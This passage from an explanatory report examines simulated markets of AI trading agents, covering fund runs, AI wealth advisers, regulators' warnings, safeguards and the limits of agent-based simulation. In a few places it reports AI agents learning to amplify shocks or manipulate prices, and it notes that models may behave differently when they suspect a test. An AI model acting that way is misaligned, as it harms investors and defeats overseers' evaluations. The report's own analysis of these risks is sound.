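|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ | All redeem below 0.5 and all stay above 0.77, with either possible in between | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | As in theory at the extremes, but only some redeem in between |
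| The fund may default | No change | All redeem at much higher θ, up to about 0.85 | Almost no change |
| Each investor sees only a noisy private signal of θ | Switch at a signal of about 0.57 | More redemptions than in theory when signals are noisy | Close to theory |

In the first version, the Q-learners switch at 0.56, the point where staying and redeeming pay the same if each of the other investors decides by coin toss. They thus act like level-1 reasoners, although they have no model of the other investors. The LLM agents did reason about the other investors, but they reached different conclusions from one another despite identical instructions and a setting that minimised randomness. At θ = 0.55, some expected everyone to stay, while others assumed a coin toss or prepared for the worst case.

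Copies of one model don't always act alike, but they disagreed only where theory allows two outcomes. When θ was clearly high or low, all 30 copies made the same choice. In a real crisis, very bad news could also lead every copy to make the same choice.

### Why the Q-learners ran from a sound fund

In the second version, θ is the probability that the fund pays in full. If it doesn't, investors who stay get nothing. The average payoff is the same as before, so investors who care only about the average should act as they did in the first version. The LLM agents calculated the average and hardly changed their behaviour.

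If θ is 0.8 and nobody else redeems, staying pays 2 four times out of five, or 1.6 on average. With the learning rate of 0.1, each default reduces a Q-learner's estimate for staying by a tenth, so five defaults in a row lower it from 1.6 to 0.94, which is less than the certain 1 from redeeming. The program then switches to redeeming and, as its exploration fades, rarely tries staying again.

Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. Dou and colleagues' speculators over-prune through the same mechanism, except that their error raised everyone's profits instead of lowering them. A default also hits everyone who stayed, so the programs' estimates fall together.

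The size of the loss affected the switching point, which fell by about 0.2 when a default still paid 0.75 and the average was unchanged. Slower learning only delayed the run. Constant exploration would counteract the error, but Anand and colleagues consider it unrealistic because training is costly.

Competition might remove this error more easily than it removes collusion. At θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.05 on average even if all 29 other investors redeem, so a firm that corrected its own program would profit immediately. In the middle range of θ, a firm could not profit by changing only its own program, because redeeming is the best response when everyone else redeems.

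The LLM agents' good performance also calls for caution, because knowledge of existing theory probably helped them in the version with private signals. In that version, all of them reasoned that the others would redeem below some cut-off, and some named "global games", the branch of theory that covers this problem. Anand and colleagues argue that the disagreement in the first version rules out mere recall of a known solution. When the researchers described the same choice without mentioning a fund, fewer agents redeemed. The researchers suggest that the financial wording makes the model more cautious. All of these results come from a single language model.

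### A market of AI wealth advisers

Kohli simulates a market where investors can trigger one another's risk limits, which can't happen in *Ex Machina* because its mutual fund has no market price. Each client has an agent that forms views on 20 shares, picks a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades immediately. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, so correlated random numbers replace an AI model's opinions.

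Half the agents have a volatility target. If a client's target is 12% and the portfolio's estimated volatility rises to 16%, the agent keeps 12/16, or 75%, of its usual holdings. Thirty per cent of agents have a drawdown limit and halve their holdings once the portfolio is more than 15% below its peak. Clients also consult their agents more often after large price moves.

Kohli measures tail loss as the five-day fall in the index, caused by the agents' own trading, that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. It was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Tail losses were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large under the AI agents as under a traditional robo-adviser, depending on the agents' market share. The robo-adviser is a program with the same views as the agents, but it reviews each client only every 21 trading days and spreads the reviews over different days. The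 estimates are imprecise. At a 5% share, the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79, so the true difference could be very small or much larger.

Ordinary volatility rose only from 19.5% a year without agents to 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a supervisor who monitored only volatility would miss the risk.

### Shared rules mattered more than shared models

In Kohli's simulations, spreading clients across ten AI model providers of equal size, in place of today's providers, had no measurable effect on tail losses. An agent that prefers one share usually sells another to buy it, so agents with the same opinions mostly move money between shares. Market-wide selling came from risk limits that reacted to the same volatility and losses at the same time.

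This result partly reflects the model's design. Each client has a fixed long-term allocation to shares, and the agent's opinions normally cause only small departures from it. An AI model that advised all its clients to leave the stock market would have a larger effect. Another of Kohli's tests is consistent with this. When one provider's models became too pessimistic for five days, the index fell by up to 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents, but by only 0.19% if it served 10%.

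Kohli also recommends model diversity to reduce crowding in individual shares, but its effect was small. Using ten equal providers reduced this crowding by 5% when agents acted strongly on their opinions. It reduced crowding by only 1%, within the margin of error, when agents acted weakly on their opinions, as in the main simulations. Tailoring the agents' views to individual clients reduced crowding by 10% to 15%.

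The next table shows how several measures changed market-wide tail losses when agents managed 5% of the market.

| Measure | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Spread each order over five days | −24% |
| Give agents different risk limits | −52% |
| Cap agents' trading on days when their combined orders are very large | −35% |
| All three together | −63% |
| Ten equal AI providers | about 0% |
| Add strong random noise to each agent's opinions | +12% |

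The 63% reduction came at no measurable cost to clients, and it stayed between 59% and 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. The best measure depended on the rule that caused the selling. Giving agents different limits helped most against volatility targets, because the agents then reacted to the same signal at different points. Slower trading helped most against drawdown limits, which cause large sudden sales. Adding random noise made the sell-offs worse and multiplied the amount of trading.

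Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of 39.7%, by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with all three measures in place. In the 2008 replay, they made the final low 1.5 points shallower because they sold early and bought back before the bottom. The historical prices already include sales by real investors with risk limits. The agents would presumably replace some of those investors, so the 2020 figure may count part of the selling twice.

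### What Kohli measured and what Kohli assumed

| Part of the model | Basis |
|---|---|
| Share returns before the agents trade | Daily data for 20 large US companies, 1990–2022 |
| Providers' market shares | Chatbot use in September 2026, or companies' spending on AI models in December 2025 |
| Views that all providers share | Another group's estimate for language models |
| How often agents trade | Set close to the turnover of US households |
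| Price impact | The square-root law, with an assumed speed of recovery |
| Agents' share of the market | Assumed, from 1% to 15% |
| Proportion of agents with each risk limit | Assumed, though funds use similar rules |
| Immediate trading by all agents | Assumed |

The measured parts make the simulated share returns realistic, but the main conclusion depends heavily on the last three rows. Nobody yet has data on how many AI advisers use automatic risk limits or how similar those limits are. If most clients had to approve each sale, the agents would behave more like the traditional robo-adviser.

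### Project Logos

*Ex Machina* uses language models but has no market price, and Kohli's market, which has prices, does not use language models. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, announced a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank that aims to combine language models with market prices. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the partners will build an agent-based model in which language models manage portfolios, and will compare the language models with managers that follow fixed rules.

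The controlled comparison should help show which behaviour comes from the language models and which from the market. The researchers want to know how the models interpret information, divide up capital and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated. BIS's *Project Logos* poster also describes plans to test the agents under stress and try ways of changing their behaviour. The partners intend to produce a working prototype and a report. The project is still under way, and they have not published any results.

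### How much AI agents trade today

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, expects the financial system to quickly become more autonomous. But *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) also cites a review of practitioners' views by the Financial Markets Standards Board as evidence that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Evident's *Bank Full Monty*, an industry newsletter, compares the risks to ghost stories for now, because agents do not trade or move customers' money autonomously at scale. It also reports that 40 of the 50 banks it tracks have at least one application that runs on OpenAI's technology.

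Other figures seem to contradict this because they measure something else. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) puts algorithmic trading based on machine learning at 60% to 70% of share trading in the US and other major markets, but that category is much broader than agents that decide for themselves what to buy. Kohli cites a survey of 938 US investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions. People who follow the same advice can still sell together, though probably less quickly than programs that trade immediately.

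Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, discussed "deep trading agents", neural networks that trade partly on their own, in his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). According to a summary in Financial Institutions News, *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*, he warned that they could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and could have incentives that conflict with the public good. Milliken (2024), in *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*, quotes him as saying that such networks "could learn the value of actively amplifying an external shock". In later simulations, Dou's planning speculators learned a similar strategy of driving prices past fundamental value and then selling.

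In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous traders could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

Official concern grew over the same period. In its *response to tsc inquiry report on ai in financial services*, the Bank of England said it expected the risks to increase, perhaps rapidly, as firms planned to use more advanced AI. By November the Financial Policy Committee was examining what happens when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The same month, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that AI agents could speed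 up runs on bank deposits (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). None of these sources reports a sell-off that autonomous agents have caused.

### Safeguards under study

The Bank of England is running scenarios and simulations that focus on herding, and it rejects the criticism that it is waiting to see what happens, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Breeden lists options to explore, including market-wide limits or "kill switches" that would stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Developers might also build public policy aims into the agents' objectives.

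Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall. Anand and colleagues favour such tools partly because they work whatever type of AI the traders use. A halt gives people time to find a faulty program or arrange new buyers, but it doesn't change the agents' rules. A Q-learner that had wrongly learned to redeem would still redeem when the halt ended.

Kohli's measures act earlier, but regulators would need to know when to use them. Kohli proposes a warning index that combines share volatility, price impact and the variability of the agents' combined orders. Across 240 simulated markets with widely varying settings, a forecast based on this index explained 56% of the variation in later tail losses in the markets Kohli held back for testing, while the concentration of AI providers explained none. To calculate the index for a real market, a supervisor would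 need the total orders of AI agents on all platforms. Kohli suggests platforms could use encryption to add up their totals, so that no firm has to reveal its clients' trades.

Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, proposes separating markets into segments so that a human fallback remains. This could contain an unforeseen failure, but only if the people in the human segment had enough money to keep trading and did not take advice from the same AI models.

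## How far a simulated market can predict deployed agents

A regulator choosing between such safeguards needs to know whether results from a simulated market will hold in a real one. In the late 1990s, Vincent Darley, Alexander Outkin and colleagues at the firm BiosGroup simulated the Nasdaq stock market before it reduced its tick size, the smallest step by which a quoted price can change. They later compared their forecasts with what happened.

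### A forecast made before the rules changed

In early 2001 US stock markets cut the tick, the smallest price increment, from 1/16 of a dollar (6.25 cents) to one cent. *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) describes the Nasdaq simulation. It has a single share whose fundamental value moves at random. Investors receive a noisy estimate of this value, and some trade on it while others follow the price trend. Market makers quote the prices at which they will buy and sell, and some learn to set these quotes by Q-learning. Nasdaq supplied records that identified the market maker behind each trade, so the team could work out individual firms' strategies. For some fairly simple strategies, the simulated version matched the real one with a precision of 60% to 70%.

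The team was particularly interested in "parasitic" traders, who outbid a large order by one tick. *Securities Markets* (2005), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, explains why a smaller tick helps them. Suppose a fund offers to buy 15,000 shares at $10.00. A parasite bids one tick more for 100 shares and buys from the next seller. If the price looks likely to fall, the parasite sells its shares to the fund at $10.00 and loses only one tick per share. That loss was 6.25 cents under the old rules and is one cent under the new ones. In the simulation, a smaller tick left the price further from fundamental value when there were many parasites.

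| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Parasitic strategies become more effective | More trading ahead of large orders, and about two-thirds fewer shares on display at the best prices (GAO) |
| Volume rises by 15% to 600% | Average daily volume rose by 3% between 2000 and 2004 (GAO) |
| Spreads cluster at certain sizes more often | Quotes clustered at multiples of five cents, but less so over time (GAO) |
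| Market makers' strategies change abruptly | Clear support (Outkin) |
| Prices become a worse guide to value | Strong but indirect evidence (Outkin) |
| The effect on investors' wealth is ambiguous | Some types of investor did not benefit (Outkin) |

Outkin (2019), in *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction*, counts five of the six forecasts as correct. The exception must be the forecast for trading volume. Nasdaq traded 1,752 million shares a day in 2000, so even the lowest forecast implied about 2,015 million, but the highest yearly average up to 2004 was 1,923 million. PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Reports Smooth Sailing with Decimal Switch* gives Nasdaq's early estimate of a 1% increase in volume.

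Five out of six is a generous score. One forecast predicted only an ambiguous effect, which is hard to prove wrong. Another, about how well prices reflect a share's true value, can't be checked because nobody can observe that value. The forecast that market makers would abruptly change their strategies described something they had already done after a tick reduction in 1997. The forecast about parasites was the real success, because it was specific and GAO later found independent evidence for it. But GAO notes that an academic researcher had predicted the same thing in 1997 by reasoning alone. The simulation could have added an estimate of the effect's size, but the one forecast that gave numbers was wrong.

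The comparison isn't a clean test either. Share prices fell sharply from March 2000, and electronic trading venues were taking business from traditional dealers, so volume might have fallen even if the tick size had stayed the same. Investors also adapted by splitting large orders into small ones to hide them from parasites, often using algorithms, and the average Nasdaq trade shrank from 808 shares in 1999 to 477 in 2004. Outkin says prediction is difficult partly because traders can adapt like this, by inventing new strategies, leaving the market or setting up their own trading venue. Firms that run AI agents could do the same.

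### Matching a simulation to real statistics

Most modellers don't have records that identify individual traders. They choose a model's parameters by comparing simulated prices with real ones, often with the method of simulated moments. A "moment" here is any summary number that a researcher can calculate from both real and simulated data. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* uses volatility, the thickness of the tails and the correlation of returns over time as examples. The researcher simulates the market with many different parameter values and keeps those that give the smallest distance:

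distance = sum over all moments of [(simulated value − real value) / sampling error]²

Suppose real daily volatility is 1.0%, with a sampling error of 0.05 percentage points, and excess kurtosis is 6, with a sampling error of 2. One set of parameters gives a volatility of 1.1% and the right kurtosis, so its distance is (0.1 / 0.05)² = 4. Another gives the right volatility and a kurtosis of 9, for a distance of (3 / 2)² = 2.25, and wins. Without the division by sampling error, the distances would be 0.01 and 9, and the first set would win easily. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) describes weighting by uncertainty as the most principled choice, but equal weights are also common. (The full method also allows for correlations between the sampling errors.)

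The choice of moments matters too. *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022) uses the method because it is fast, but reports the criticism that researchers pick the moments arbitrarily and may leave out important features of the market.

A simulated market can match the statistics of real prices even if its parameters are wrong. Ghoulmié's price-impact rule divides excess demand per trader by market depth, so if every trader's orders and the depth both double, prices stay the same. Price data therefore can't identify either number separately, no matter how many moments the researcher uses. But the two versions predict different price changes when a newcomer trades. With 100 traders, a fund that adds 20 shares of demand moves the price by 2% if the depth is 10 and by 1% if it is 20. *Agent-Based Modelling* (2020) calls matching statistical properties a "quite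 weak form of calibration" because many sets of parameters can give the same output.

Researchers can test for this problem by generating artificial data with known parameters and checking whether their method recovers them. Platt (2019), in *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, compared the estimates from several methods and found that Bayesian methods, which assign a probability to each possible parameter value, consistently beat methods that minimise the distance between simulated and observed data. But Platt concluded that no existing technique could definitively calibrate a large model.

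Recovering the parameters also doesn't show that the model is right, because different mechanisms can produce similar prices. In the comparison by Hashimoto and colleagues, traders with hand-written rules and traders with a learned policy both came close to real Japanese share prices. The Nasdaq simulation produced fat tails although its fundamental value had none and its traders had no explicit tendency to herd. Outkin suggests several possible causes, including the traders' memory and the gap between buying and selling prices, without settling on one. Price statistics alone seldom reveal the mechanism, which a modeller needs to know to predict the effect of a rule. For example, a rule that broke up the groups of traders who act together in Cont and Bouchaud's model would make crashes rarer there but have no effect in the Nasdaq simulation.

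### Copying the deployed agent

This difficulty is smaller when the traders are AI agents. The Nasdaq team had to infer how human dealers made decisions, but a researcher with access to an AI agent can run the deployed system itself in the simulation, with the same model, prompt, memory and tools. The researcher can also rerun a market from a chosen moment with one change, as Tran and Yu did in their audit of pricing agents.

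A simulated copy of an agent is useful only while it matches the deployed agent. In Ouyang and Sui's share market, replacing Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B reduced large pricing errors to tiny ones. A provider can update a model at any time, a firm can rewrite its prompt, and an agent's memory grows as it trades. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt and memory that was tested, and the firm would have to repeat the test after each important change.

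Even an unchanged model may give different outputs for the same input. According to Saxena and colleagues, OpenAI promised only "mostly" deterministic output when a user fixed the random seed, and users could not reproduce results this way through Google's interface. With such models, a researcher can estimate how often crashes happen but may be unable to replay a particular crash to find its cause.

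The agents in that experiment also had no tools, and they all received the same public information. A deployed agent might search the news, run calculations or pass its orders through a separate program that enforces risk limits. Such tools could steady the market, for example by helping agents calculate fundamental value, but they could also make many agents sell at once, for example if all the agents read the same news service. Published descriptions of trading systems often omit details needed to reproduce them. Only 47 of the 80 systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely came with a description of how the simulation or market executed their orders.

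A model's training data may also contain the answers to a test. Some models recognised the forecasting experiment that Saxena and colleagues gave them, and in a test on historical prices, the training data might include the prices that came next. Xia and colleagues found that 50 of the 80 studies reported tuning their systems on earlier data and testing them on later data. For a language model, this is enough only if the test period also comes after its training data ends.

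A model may also act differently because it suspects a test. Breeden cites evidence that some AI models behave differently in testing than in real life. Goldstein's assumption that an algorithm can't tell a laboratory from a real market is reasonable for a Q-learner, which sees only a few numbers, but less so for a language model, which can read its instructions. A market with one share, a constant dividend and exactly 50 periods is obviously artificial. An agent that would collude or manipulate prices with real money might therefore behave well in the simulation. Checking whether a model recognises a published experiment doesn't rule this out, because a model can suspect a test it has never read about.

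One useful check would be to give the copy the inputs that the deployed agent received on past trading days and compare their decisions. If the two differ more than two runs of the same agent normally do, something is missing from the copy. This check would catch a wrong prompt or a missing tool, and the real inputs would make the test harder for the copy to recognise. But most records come from ordinary days, so they can't show whether the copy would match the deployed agent in a crisis.

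### The rest of the market

A firm can put a copy of its own agent in a simulated market, but it usually can't copy its rivals' agents, and it can't copy human traders. The simulation needs substitutes for both, and one popular method is to prompt a language model to imitate a particular kind of investor.

*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such instructions work. It used 32 agents, one for each combination of four traits and two starting styles, fundamental and technical trading (which relies on past prices and volumes). The agents traded five US shares at actual 2024 prices. Every ten trading days, the agents saw how the other style would have performed and how many agents were using it, and decided whether to switch.

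For each trait, 16 agents had an instruction describing it and 16 had a neutral instruction. Each agent received a score for how closely its switching fitted the trait. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen agent with the trait instruction scored higher than one with the neutral instruction, counting ties as half. If the trait instruction had no effect, the figure would be about 50%. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

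| Trait | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5-72B | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion: keep the same style after a loss | 84%* | 79%* | 76%* | 79%* | 78%* |
| Herding: switch to the more popular style | 55% | 54% | 55% | 68%* | 81%* |
| Wealth comparison: switch to the more profitable style | 68%* | 59% | 51% | 51% | 93%* |
| Mispricing: switch to fundamental trading when prices are wrong | 61% | 48% | 47% | 51% | 72%* |

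Only the loss-aversion instruction worked in all four models. The two other significant results are weak evidence, because 12 independent tests with no real effects would still produce at least two significant results about 12% of the time.

The mispricing test was unfair to the language models. Its score depends on share returns over the following 20 days, which weren't available to the agents, and their data included figures on debt and cash flow but no estimate of what a share was worth. They may have failed to respond to mispricing because their data didn't reveal it. The herding test doesn't have this problem, because the agents were given the number of others using each style. The herding failure is more worrying for studies of sell-offs, since a simulated crowd that doesn't herd when instructed to will make the market look too safe.

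Li and colleagues used historical prices, so their agents' orders had no effect on the market. A simulation of a sell-off has to include the effect of orders on prices, and a small error in that effect can greatly change the predicted fall. In the earlier sell-off example, prices would fall by a total of 20% instead of 8% if orders moved them 60% more than the modeller assumed.

Large markets are also expensive to simulate. In one run of the forecasting market, six agents make 50 forecasts each, for a total of 300. A market of 10,000 agents would need 500,000. A researcher could save money by letting each simulated agent decide for thousands of accounts, but those accounts would always trade together, so the researcher would have assumed the herding that the simulation was supposed to measure.

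### How many runs a rare event needs

If a bubble has a probability p of forming in each run, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each run has a 10% chance of producing a bubble, six runs have a 53% chance of showing none. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

| Chance of a bubble per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
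|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Ten of the 15 models that Saxena and colleagues tested never formed a bubble, but five of those ten had only six runs each. No bubbles in six runs is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true bubble rate as high as 39%. With no bubbles in 20 runs, the limit falls to 14%. The prices provide more information than this count. Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 every time, so a bubble among its copies is much less likely than the 39% limit suggests. The uncertainty in the count matters more for a model like GPT-4o Mini, whose prices moved well away from fundamental value.

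Comparing two designs takes even more runs. If one design produces a bubble 10% of the time and another 20%, a researcher needs about 200 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Starting each run just after a large fall in prices would make crashes more common, so the researcher would need fewer runs. But these runs would estimate the chance of a crash after such a fall, and the researcher would also need to estimate how often such falls happen.

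More runs reduce only random error. If the price impact is wrong, a thousand runs will give a precise estimate for the wrong market.

### Three kinds of claim

The easiest claim to support is that something can happen. A single run can show that a set of agents can produce a bubble under the rules of the simulation. In the mixed markets of Saxena and colleagues, for example, two bubble-prone models out of six could be enough to produce one. Whether the same could happen in a real market depends on whether the conditions that caused the bubble also exist there, so a researcher has to identify them. Failing to find a bubble is much weaker evidence that one can't happen.

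Showing that one design is riskier than another is harder. Project Logos could use such comparisons to study herding. Some errors affect both designs equally and don't change their ranking, but the ranking can depend on the assumptions. In Kohli's simulations, for example, the best safeguard depended on the type of risk limit that caused the selling. A researcher should therefore repeat the comparison with different price impacts, mixtures of traders and prompts, and trust the ranking only if it stays the same.

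The hardest claims to support are predictions of how often something will happen in a real market, or how large it will be. They require a simulation with realistic agents, people, price impact and news, in the right proportions, and a record of earlier forecasts that came true. The Nasdaq team had far better data on its traders than most modellers do, and its volume forecast still failed, even though the forecast range was enormous.

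Nobody yet has a record of comparing forecasts from simulated markets of AI agents with what happened in real ones. If a simulation produces a sell-off in 10% of its runs, that figure isn't an estimate of the risk in a real market. Breeden suggests that central banks could one day use a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the financial system, to explore how things might go wrong. Even without a forecasting record, it could help find dangerous scenarios. Before anyone relied on its probabilities, its builders would need to publish forecasts ahead of real changes, such as a new trading rule or the replacement of a widely used model, and compare them with what followed.
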